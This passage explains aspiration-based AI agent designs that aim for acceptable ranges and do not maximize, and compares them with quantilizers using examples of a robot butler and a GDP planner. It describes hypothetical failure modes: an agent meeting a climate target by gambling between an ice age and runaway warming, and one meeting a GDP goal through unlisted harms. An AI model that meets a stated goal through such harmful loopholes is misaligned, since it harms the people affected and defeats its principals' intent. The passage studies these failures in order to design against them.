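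The aspiration set has to be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. A principal who wanted GDP to rise might ask for 1 to 3 percentage points of extra growth, a change in working hours of no more than half an hour a week, and no fall in the time parents spend with their children.

With a single quantity and an exact target, the algorithm is fairly simple. The agent works backwards from the end of the task and finds, for each situation and action, the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach. It then repeats these steps:

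1. For each action, it adopts the current target if that lies within the action's range, or else the nearest end of the range.
2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
3. It acts and sees what happens. If the action's target was, say, a quarter of the way up that action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new situation's range.

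*[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* illustrates this with a robot butler that goes shopping for apples. The butler can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time only two times in three. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples.

| Choice at home | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
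| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is 3.5 apples, which lies within the range for walking and for public transport. If the butler walks, it arrives with a target of 3.5. That is a sixth of the way from 3 to 6, so it buys two packs with probability one sixth.

If it takes public transport, its target of 3.5 is three quarters of the way from 2 to 4. If it arrives in time, its new target is three quarters of the way from 3 to 6, or 5.25, so it buys two packs with a probability of three quarters. If it arrives too late, the new target is zero. The average target is still 2/3 × 5.25 = 3.5.

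| | No apples | Three | Six | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Public transport | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

This works in general because each new target keeps its relative position, so the averages carry through from one step to the next. The group proves that the expected total equals the target if the target is within reach and the agent's model of the world is correct. No real model is entirely correct, and an error in the estimated chance of catching the bus shifts the average.

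With several quantities, the combinations the agent can reach form a complicated shape. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simpler one whose corners are the results of reference policies. There is one more policy than there are quantities, so two quantities give a triangle. The agent moves the aspiration set towards each action's simplified shape, shrinking it if necessary, until it fits. It then picks one action freely, adds others that pull the average back towards the acceptable set, and gives the first action as much probability as it can. The computation stays manageable, and in simulations with up to eight quantities, finding suitable reference policies took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, where d is the number of quantities.

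### Using the freedom that remains

Usually only a few policies maximize a quantity, but many keep it within an acceptable range. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to favour safer actions. Their criteria include

- how much the total is likely to vary,
- how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people, and
- "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or wanted to.

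They recommend making safer actions more likely while keeping some randomness, because always choosing the action that scores best on these criteria would be maximization again. Like Taylor, they regard randomness as a protection in itself, because a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is true only if harmful ways of meeting the aspiration are rare.

A criterion applied only to the next step can lead to more extreme actions later. Suppose the butler must pick ten apples in five days and can pick at most four a day. A rule that favours small actions lets it pick none for the first two days, but then it has to pick two on the third day and the maximum of four on each of the last two. Dima and colleagues also describe versions that account for later steps, but these require more computation.

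### Meeting an average by gambling

An expected total of 5 can come from a guaranteed 5 or from an even chance of 0 and 10. The project's example is an agent that has to restore the Earth's climate, as measured by average global temperature. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature exactly right.

A gamble does little harm in the weekly shopping because a bad week, unlike an ice age, can be corrected with the next order. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve, so it sets each target at 26 minus the current stock, which makes the order larger after a bad week.

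The project replies that the agent shouldn't choose freely among all policies with the right average. A preference for low variation makes a guaranteed 5 more likely than the gamble, just as it favours walking over public transport. But this is only a preference, and the theorem about averages doesn't rule out the gamble.

A stronger reply is to add the probability of a bad outcome as another quantity. The principal could require an expected total of 5 and at most a 1 per cent chance of ending below 3. The gamble no longer qualifies, because it ends at 0 half the time. The algorithm's guarantee covers the new requirement because a probability is an expected value. However, the principal has to think of each bad outcome in advance, and there may be many.

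Upper limits don't prevent every kind of excess either. The project's introduction acknowledges that the agent might cause someone else to maximize a quantity, and leaves that problem for others to solve. A quantilizer is at least unlikely to do this if people rarely do it.

### What the principal has to supply

| | Quantilizer | Aspiration-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the amount | A sample of ordinary conduct, plus q | An acceptable range |
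| Source of the means | The same sample | Ranges for other quantities, plus safety criteria |
| What the agent must predict | How well each action serves the goal | The probability of every consequence it tracks |
| Harm nobody listed | At most 1/q times the ordinary amount | No guarantee |
| Unprecedented goals | Mostly out of reach | Possible if the model is right |

A quantilizer with a good record of past plans can work from the instruction "Raise GDP" alone. An aspiration-based agent needs the principal to first specify the amount and list whatever else matters. If the principal in the earlier example forgets to mention time with children, the agent may raise GDP by having parents mind each other's children for pay.

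People seem able to state a satisfactory level for a quantity, at least for small tasks. Hegelich and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 software agents written by computer science students. The agents generally stopped improving a quantity once it reached a satisfactory level, and often changed that level during the search. But the students had well-defined problems. A finance minister who has never thought about childcare hours may not know what range to give.

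The two designs can also support each other. A ministry could use the record of 1,000 plans to find the usual ranges of growth, working hours and childcare, and give these to the agent as its aspiration set. It could also use the record as the default policy that the agent should stay close to. The agent's target ranges would then come from past plans, but it could combine measures in ways that no earlier plan had. However, it would not have the quantilizer's bound on unlisted harm.

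Later work on aspirations has mostly taken up parts of the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents an agent that learns by trial and error and prioritizes reaching a set level over maximizing its reward. It adjusts how widely it explores based on how close it is to that level. The paper recommends the method for tasks such as power control and inventory management, where the main concern is keeping supplies above a minimum. The agent needs only one level, but as with any satisficer, nothing limits how far it can exceed that level.
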